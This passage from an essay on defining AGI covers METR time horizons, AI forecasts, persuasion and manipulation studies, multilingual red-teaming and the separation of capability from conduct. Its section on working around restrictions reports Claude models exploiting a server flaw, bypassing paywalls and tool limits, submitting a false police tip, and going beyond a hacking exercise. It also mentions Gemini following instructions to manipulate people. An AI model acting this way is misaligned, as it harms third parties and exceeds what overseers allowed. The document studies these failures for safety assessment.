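Here p is the chance that the model succeeds, t is how long the task takes a human expert, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The model's 50 per cent time horizon is h, because p is one half when t equals h. If h is 8 hours and b is 1, the model succeeds at 80 per cent of 2-hour tasks and 20 per cent of 32-hour tasks, so its 80 per cent horizon is 2 hours. These are the times a human would need, and the model is usually several times faster.

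*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the 50 per cent horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. In March, Cotra (2026) wrote *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* because Claude Opus 4.6 already had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. The uncertainty range for that estimate was 5.3 to 66 hours, as METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. In May, Claude Mythos Preview had an 80 per cent horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes, and METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

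METR added much longer tasks in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

### What the time horizon predicts

The trend supports forecasts about software tasks. A model's 12-hour horizon would have to double about 3.7 times to reach 160 hours, roughly a month of full-time work. That takes about 15 months if the horizon doubles every four months and 26 months if it doubles every seven.

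Errors in the human times would not change these dates much. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a plausible systematic error could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. An error of that size would shift the dates by about 1.2 doublings, or five months at the faster rate.

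It is less clear that each doubling is an equal step. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues more broadly that no measure of AI ability has equal units in the way a thermometer does. A steady line on METR's chart therefore does not establish that intelligence is growing steadily.

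Extrapolating from software to jobs in general is harder still. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises people for sharing the chart to suggest that AI will soon replace many knowledge workers. METR says that an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI could do all jobs. Its tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score them. Most of the experts who set the task times attended one of the world's top 100 universities, but they start each task as a new employee would, without knowing the project or the colleagues. Most jobs also involve other people and produce results that are harder to score.

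METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked at other kinds of work, including self-driving and using ordinary computer programs. METR found similar exponential trends at very different levels, and expects horizons across all valuable work to differ by factors of hundreds or more.

Judging by companies' own data, the gap can be large. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares extrapolations of METR's 80 per cent horizon with figures from work inside OpenAI and Google. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. If horizons on real work followed the same trend from a lower starting point, a factor of 33 would put them only five doublings behind, or 20 months at the faster rate. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly than the extrapolations between June and October.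 If that continues, the delay will keep growing.

### Has AGI already arrived?

A 2026 comment in *Nature* argued that AGI already exists, and other researchers disagreed. One way to tell whether they disagree about facts or definitions is to imagine that both sides accept the same list of what current systems can and cannot do. If they would still disagree about whether AGI exists, they must mean different things by "AGI".

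| Standard | What people could disagree about | Kind of disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus's weaker question | Whether one system can pass all four tests | Fact |
| The expert panel's definition | Whether AI outperforms top professionals in every non-physical job | Fact, but expensive to check |
| OpenAI's charter | Whether unpaid care counts as valuable work | Definition |
| OpenAI's charter, once that is settled | Whether AI outperforms people at most of the work | Fact |
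| A standard based on *nzelu* | Whether an unreliable system can be intelligent at all | Definition |

Much of the public argument is probably about definitions. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list eight meanings of "general" in machine learning research, including doing many tasks, learning any task, and coping with data unlike the training data. A model could easily be general in the first sense but not the third.

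Whether AI meets a definition still depends on facts about its performance, especially on work that is hard to grade. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's November update included tasks that need judgement. Models designed new tests of AI, but METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results are evidence against the claim that AI has met the expert panel's definition, but they cannot refute it, because a system may fail a tenth of an occupation's tasks and still qualify.

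Computer scientists told Science News in 2025 that AI was already having major effects, even though there was no consensus on whether AGI was near or had already arrived. An employer deciding whether to use AI for legal briefs needs to know how often it invents cases, and would still need to find that out if everyone agreed on a definition of AGI.

### Forecasts that anyone can check

If vague definitions were the main problem with AGI forecasts, forecasts of concrete measures should be much more accurate. The writer Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of such forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

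| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
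| A famous unsolved mathematics problem | About 2054 (AI researchers, December 2024) | Apparently solved in September 2026, but not formally validated when Todd wrote |

The first four forecasts were worded clearly enough for everyone to agree that they were wrong, which is an advantage over forecasts of AGI. If the mathematical solution holds up, the last of the four was off by about 28 years. Clear wording does not make the future easier to predict, so differing definitions cannot explain all the spread in AGI forecasts.

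AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) found that four of the five prominent predictions it had settled by September had expected too much too soon: that AI would make radiologists obsolete, write 90 per cent of code, become smarter than any human, and join the workforce as agents. Five predictions chosen for their prominence are weak evidence. The result is also compatible with Todd's apparently opposite finding, because Todd mostly scored benchmarks and revenue, whereas three of the four misses were about AI replacing or surpassing people across a whole job or more. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

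Concrete measures therefore solve only part of the problem. A score of 94 per cent on FrontierMath means the same to everyone, but people still need a definition of AGI to judge how much progress towards AGI it represents.

### Would social or moral criteria push the date back?

None of these surveys or checklists compares dates with and without a social or moral requirement, so they don't directly estimate its effect. But if a definition requires a system to meet every criterion, adding another can only delay AGI or leave the date unchanged. For example, a forecaster who expects good social skills in 2030 and good robot hands in 2035 would forecast AGI in 2035 with or without the social requirement.

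How much a new social criterion lowers an AGI forecast depends on whether AI's social ability improves along with the abilities already required, which researchers have barely tested. A forecaster might give AI a 50 per cent chance of meeting the existing criteria by 2040 and an 80 per cent chance of meeting the social one. If the two are independent, the chance of meeting both is 40 per cent. If AI meets the social criterion in every future in which it meets the existing ones, the chance stays at 50 per cent.

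The effect on forecasts also depends on which test the definition uses. Current models already match people on most written tests of social understanding, so adding one of those would probably not change the forecast. Requiring a model to work well with colleagues for months might well push the date back. The AI agents METR tested did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judged the whole result than when an automatic check scored it. This is only indirect evidence, because handling a messy programming task is different from handling a conflict between people.

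Participants in the researchers' surveys were told to ignore any part of a task where being human is itself an advantage, such as being accepted on a jury. This excludes a delay that could arise if a definition required people to accept and trust the system, since they might not do so as soon as the machine was capable.

Moral criteria also complicate forecasts because AI developers could meet them and later fall short. Once developers know how to build a system that can prove theorems, they are unlikely to lose that ability, but good conduct can disappear with the next model or when a teammate cheats. A system might meet a standard of trustworthiness in 2030 and its successor fail it in 2031, which would leave forecasters without a single date to predict. A definition would also build in a delay if trust required a record of good behaviour, as it does for Chewa adults who have known a child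 for years. If the required record were five years long, nobody could declare a system released in 2030 to be AGI before 2035, however well it behaved.

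## Does leaving out social and moral competence distort risk assessment?

A definition of AGI could distort risk assessment if safety teams looked only for the abilities it lists. They might miss a dangerous skill that isn't listed, such as manipulating people, or overlook bad conduct in a highly skilled system. Recent experiments and incidents suggest that both dangers are real. But most of the evidence comes from safety researchers who looked for these dangers regardless of what AGI definitions left out.

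### Changing minds in nine minutes

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, asked 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom how far they agreed with political statements. Most then spent an average of nine minutes discussing the subject with an AI model that was trying to persuade them, and everyone rated the statements again. Those who talked to a model moved by an average of 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, compared with those who did not. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, and those who disagreed at the start by 26.5. A month later, 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained.

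The models persuaded people mainly by making factual claims. Instructions to concentrate on information raised the effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points, while tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. The extra information was often wrong. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to concentrate on information, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. The errors were probably a by-product and not what persuaded people, because another model became no more persuasive when the researchers told it to make things up. Someone who measured only persuasiveness would have recorded an improvement and missed the drop in accuracy.

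These results raise a problem for laws that use computing power to decide which models need extra safeguards. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that ten times as much computing power would add 1.6 points to a model's persuasive effect, less than half the difference between two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size. They also raised the effect of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 to 9 points, matching the older version of GPT-4o. Training the small model took roughly 7.5 × 10^23 operations, a thirteenth of the level at which European law presumes systemic risk. However, a specially trained version of GPT-4o picked the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies at each turn, so the system as a whole was not small.

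Participants received a fee, and few people may want to spend nine minutes of their own time arguing about politics with a chatbot. The models also date from May 2025 or earlier, and later work suggests greater influence. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) extends the findings from opinions to behaviour, and *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) finds that AI is more persuasive than people who are good at persuasion.

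### Manipulation in three countries

Persuasion can be harmless, as when a doctor talks a patient out of smoking. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) define manipulation as influence that bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason. They recruited 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India for tasks about public policy, investments and health supplements. Two groups talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal. They instructed it to use manipulative tactics with one group and not to deceive the other. A third group read one-sided arguments on cards.

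In the conversations about public policy, the model used tactics such as appeals to guilt or false urgency in 30.3 per cent of its replies when instructed to, and in 8.8 per cent when not. The researchers found no significant difference between the two versions in how often people changed their beliefs or agreed to sign a petition, though both did better than the cards. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with smaller changes of belief, perhaps because people noticed them. How often a model uses manipulative tactics is therefore a poor guide to how well they work.

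The results also varied by country. Indian participants differed significantly from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons, while British and American participants did not differ significantly from each other in most comparisons. In the health and policy tasks, Indian participants' beliefs strengthened less than other participants', but they more often agreed to act or to give up part of their payment. A company that asked only about beliefs might conclude that its model had little influence in India.

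The difference between the countries is a good reason not to assume that a result from Britain holds in India, but it doesn't establish that Indians are easier to manipulate. The policies under discussion differed between countries, and the researchers combined the different versions of the experiment before comparing countries. Some of the difference may also come from how readily people sign a petition or give money, whoever asks them.

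### Safeguards in other languages

A model's safeguards can also work in one language and fail in another. In late 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and the organisation Humane Intelligence held a red-teaming challenge, in which people try to make AI systems misbehave. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) calls it the first multilingual and multicultural red-teaming exercise focused on the Asia-Pacific. Testers looked for cultural biases that matter in the region, across ten languages and nine countries. According to the *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026), safeguards were weaker in regional languages than in English, and testers got round them more often.

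Part of the gap may be due to the testers, since people may be better at provoking a biased answer in their own language. A biased remark is also far less harmful than the mass casualties that company frameworks are meant to prevent. But if a safeguard against dangerous requests fails in Malay, someone in Texas can exploit that weakness with a translation program.

National AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test AI, have since worked on this together. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) reports an exercise by participants from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The exercise examined how well safeguards held, how good the models' refusals were and how reliable the evaluators were. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) adds that the institutes gave two models,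 Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages. An AI model scored the answers, and people checked the scores.

The human check matters because an AI judge can have the same weaknesses as the model it judges. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 10 per cent of English prompts and 20 per cent of Kiswahili ones. If the judge catches 95 per cent of the harmful answers in English but only half of those in Kiswahili, the measured rates will be nearly equal, at 9.5 and 10 per cent.

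The same network of institutes has also tested AI agents in nine languages for fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Two models acted as agents, two others judged them, and people then marked the results. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) treats this mainly as a trial of the methods because testing agents is so new. Its scores are therefore a weak basis for ranking models.

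Definitions of AGI don't cause these gaps. A definition that included social competence but relied on an English test would leave safeguards in Kiswahili just as poorly tested. But both problems probably arise because the people who write the tests tend to start with their own language and their own idea of a normal user.

### Working around restrictions

A highly capable model can also show poor restraint. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of unintended action that its Claude models took on real websites and servers. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, accessed data that should have required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around a tool's limits. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases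 it has found had minimal real-world impact.

Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On a site about unsolved murders, it filled in a Philadelphia police form, suggesting that it might have information about one of them. The tip was marked as spam and never reached investigators.

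Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that when Claude cannot complete a task, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. Persistence is usually a strength, and a test scored only on task completion will reward it. Suppose ten of the 100 tasks in such a test need a document behind a paywall. A model that stops at the paywall and reports the problem scores 90, while an equally able model that gets round the paywall scores 100.

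Some cases may reflect a failure of social understanding rather than a lack of restraint. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, may not have grasped that the police page concerned real victims. A tester could check this with the *NormAct* method by rerunning the task with a reminder that real detectives read the tips.

Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, notes that Anthropic did not say how many incidents it found or what share of runs they affected. The company was still reviewing records when it published the report, and had switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations in the meantime.

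Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes an earlier test, in which the UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs (21 per cent), the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual safeguards against hacking, so the rate is weak evidence about ordinary use. But the institute had set out to measure hacking ability, and a score for retrieving the data would not have shown that the model had gone beyond the exercise or affected anyone outside it.

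### Why the definition may not matter

None of this evidence suggests that a definition of AGI caused anyone to overlook a danger. Companies base their thresholds on particular harms that a system could cause without being generally intelligent, so a team can test for those harms without deciding what intelligence is.

The researchers behind these findings also measured social influence and conduct without waiting for a new definition. Several researchers who ran the British persuasion experiments worked at the UK AI Security Institute. Google DeepMind counted manipulative tactics even though its framework for AGI leaves out propensities. Burnell and colleagues, who wrote that framework, say assessors could also compare propensities with a human baseline. They add that tests of cognitive ability cannot replace testing a finished system in the work it will do.

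A separate test may be easy to drop. OpenAI removed persuasion from its main framework, and its definition of AGI did not prevent this. Including persuasion in the definition would not have protected it for long, though, because companies write their own definitions too. Laws offer better protection because a company can't rewrite them.

Definitions may also affect risk assessment more subtly, by influencing what laboratories work on. If laboratories compete to reach AGI, and AGI means reasoning, knowledge and paid work, they have less reason to spend money on tests of trustworthiness. This is plausible, but these studies did not measure it. Other pressures, such as customer demand for reliable agents, encourage such testing.

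The thresholds deserve more of the criticism than the definitions do. OpenAI's requirement that a danger be immediate or irreversible tends to exclude persuasion, and the company could revise that requirement without changing its definition of AGI.

### The orthogonality thesis

The practice of testing ability and conduct separately rests on an idea that Nick Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis. It holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, so a highly intelligent machine could have making paperclips as its only goal. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, like the axes of a chart. If one axis showed intelligence and the other showed goals, then according to the thesis a mind could exist at almost any point on the chart.

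The usual argument for the orthogonality thesis divides an agent into parts. One part predicts what would happen after each possible action, another searches through the actions, and a third ranks the outcomes. If a programmer reverses the ranking in a chess program, it will choose losing moves, but it will predict and search as well as before. Defenders of the thesis argue that changing the ranking could likewise leave prediction and search intact in a mind with any level of ability.

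The orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not how likely anyone is to build them. It also depends on the meaning of "intelligence", which Bostrom uses for skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. If intelligence included good goals by definition, the thesis would be false, but the paperclip machine would be just as possible and just as dangerous. People would need another word for its abilities. Chewa speakers already have one, *-chenjela*, and can use it of a clever child who lacks *nzelu*. Their view that *nzelu* requires responsibility is therefore compatible with the thesis.

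Some philosophers in the Kantian tradition would reject the thesis because they believe that moral truths exist and that a fully rational agent could not recognise one without being moved by it. On this view, a sufficiently intelligent machine would become good. Defenders of the thesis usually side with David Hume, who thought that reason alone does not motivate anyone. The AI agents that broke a clear rule in Vaid's experiments cannot settle this disagreement, because a Kantian could say that they were not rational enough.

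A more practical objection is that developers don't choose a language model's abilities and goals separately. Both come from human writing and later training, so changing one may change the other. Hackenburg and colleagues found such links, though not all were reassuring. Selecting the replies most likely to persuade made open models 2.3 points more persuasive but reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. Training the same models to copy successful conversations raised accuracy by 4.9 points and left persuasiveness about the same.

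So ability and good conduct can rise together, move in opposite directions or change one at a time, depending on the training. This doesn't refute the orthogonality thesis, which is about possible minds, but the thesis doesn't show that ability and conduct are unrelated in real systems. Developers need to retest conduct after each round of training, even if the training was only meant to improve a skill.

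*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* raises a different problem. If general intelligence itself made humans a threat to their own survival, even an AGI with good values would be dangerous, and a high score for responsibility would not show that it was safe.

This argument relies on a single species, humans, which differ from horseshoe crabs in more than intelligence. For instance, humans form rival groups that arm themselves against each other. But a weaker version of the argument is sound. A powerful, well-behaved system can still make a serious mistake, and someone can steal and retrain it. Safeguards against dangerous abilities should therefore apply to such systems too.

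### Two rules for AGI

Adding responsibility to definitions of AGI that leave it out could go wrong, as an invented example shows. Suppose a government counts a system as AGI if it scores above the human median on all ten cognitive faculties that Burnell and colleagues list. They don't propose this rule. Critics then persuade the government to add social responsibility as an eleventh faculty. The table compares two systems under the old and new rules.

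| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Score on each of the ten faculties | 99th percentile | 60th percentile |
| Score for social responsibility | 5th percentile | 60th percentile |
| Old rule: above the median on all ten | AGI | AGI |
| New rule: above the median on all eleven | Not AGI | AGI |
| Able to help a novice make a biological weapon | Yes | No |

System A is more capable but less responsible than almost everyone, so it counts as AGI under the old rule but not under the new one, which adds responsibility to the definition. If the law requires an outside audit of every AGI, the new rule exempts System A and leaves System B subject to the audit. This is a mistake, because a capable system is more dangerous when it is irresponsible.

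The new rule also gives developers an incentive to let their systems become less trustworthy. A developer whose system scores at the 51st percentile for responsibility could avoid the audit by letting the score fall to the 49th. Under the old rule, the developer would gain nothing from that drop.

A hazard threshold avoids this problem. System A can help a novice make a weapon, so it crosses a threshold for biological weapons whether or not anyone calls it AGI. Changing the definition would do harm only where a legal duty depended on the word "AGI". Few if any laws now work that way, so the danger is mostly hypothetical. It could become real if legislators wrote AGI into safety laws or the public took "not AGI" to mean "not dangerous".

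The new rule works better when the AGI label is used to grant permission. Suppose hospitals may let a system order drugs without a doctor's approval only if it counts as AGI. System A would qualify under the old rule but, rightly, not under the new one. Whether responsibility belongs in the definition therefore depends on what the definition is for. People want a broad definition for warning about risks and a strict one for granting permission, and a single definition of AGI can't be both.

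A government could keep the new rule and cover clever but irresponsible systems with a separate law, but that law would need one measure of cleverness and another of responsibility. Once the government has both measures, it can write the audit rule and the hospital rule directly, and it no longer needs AGI as a legal category.

### Reporting cleverness and responsibility separately

The Chewa vocabulary suits this approach because it has words for the parts as well as the whole. An adult choosing a child for an important errand wants to know who has *nzelu*. An adult warning a neighbour about a cunning thief needs to describe cleverness without responsibility. If *nzelu* were the only word available, the adult could say only that the thief lacked it, and the neighbour might expect a fool.

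A single score for AI would have the same problem. Suppose ability and responsibility each count for half. A brilliant but untrustworthy system might score 99 for ability and 5 for responsibility, for an average of 52. A mediocre but fairly dependable system might score 44 and 60, which also averages 52. The first needs strict containment and the second may need only supervision, but a reader couldn't tell that from the combined score.

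Google DeepMind's manipulation results also support separate scores within a single skill, one for how often a model tries to manipulate people and one for how often it succeeds. A model that rarely tried but usually succeeded would be most dangerous in the hands of a fraudster, so its developer should control who can use it and for what. A model that tried constantly but clumsily would bother ordinary users every day, so its developer should retrain it. Developers couldn't tell from a single manipulation score which of these responses their model needed.

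Separate reporting has drawbacks. Buyers and journalists like a single number, and a company could advertise its system's ability and put its conduct in a footnote. Conduct is also harder to measure, since a system may behave well only when it detects a test. A low rate of misconduct in a test is therefore weaker evidence than a high rate, which shows that the system will misbehave even while testers are watching.

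### Whose morality sets the scale?

Anyone who scores responsibility has to decide what counts as responsible. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues warn that if only large companies promote their vision of AGI, whose values prevail will depend on power rather than legitimacy. They also note that critics have accused human intelligence tests of racism and of ignoring how disabled people perform in a broader social setting. A test of morality could do even more damage, because a low score would label people immoral rather than unintelligent.

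That danger arises only if the test needs a human baseline. To find the 5th percentile in the invented example, someone would have to rank thousands of people by how responsible they are and decide which countries they should come from. A fixed standard avoids this. Claude Mythos 5 stayed within the limits of the exercise in 34 of 43 runs, and readers can judge that figure without knowing how the average Zambian or American would have done.

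Reporting conduct separately also limits the effects of disagreement about it. If a panel in Lusaka and a panel in London give the same system different marks for responsibility, its reasoning scores and the threshold for biological weapons stay the same. If responsibility were part of the definition of AGI, whether the system qualified could depend on which panel marked it.

Much of the conduct that worries safety teams is not morally controversial. Few communities would approve of sending a made-up tip to murder detectives or breaking into a stranger's server during an exercise. Assessors could start with cases like these, where panels from many countries agree. Where people differ, such as on when to defer to an elder, assessors could publish a separate result for each community, along with any disagreement within it.

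People from those communities would need a say in designing the evaluation as well as marking the answers. In the safety institutes' multilingual exercise, Kenyan staff assessed the Kiswahili answers and wrote the analysis of them. The institutes discussed the categories of harm together, but Singapore built the tools that applied them. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Kenya did not choose the models, define the measures or repeat the evaluation. A Kenyan marker can recognise that an answer in Kiswahili is disrespectful to elders, but the results will not record this if the score sheet has no category for it.

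It is harder to decide to whom a system should be responsible. When researchers instructed Gemini 3 Pro to use manipulative tactics on participants, it did so. Each manipulative reply would raise its score for obedience but lower its score for honesty towards the listener. Chewa speakers have separate terms for these qualities, *-mvela* for being attentive and obedient and *-khulupilika* for being trustworthy. Assessors could likewise score separately how well a system follows its instructions and how honestly it treats the people it deals with.
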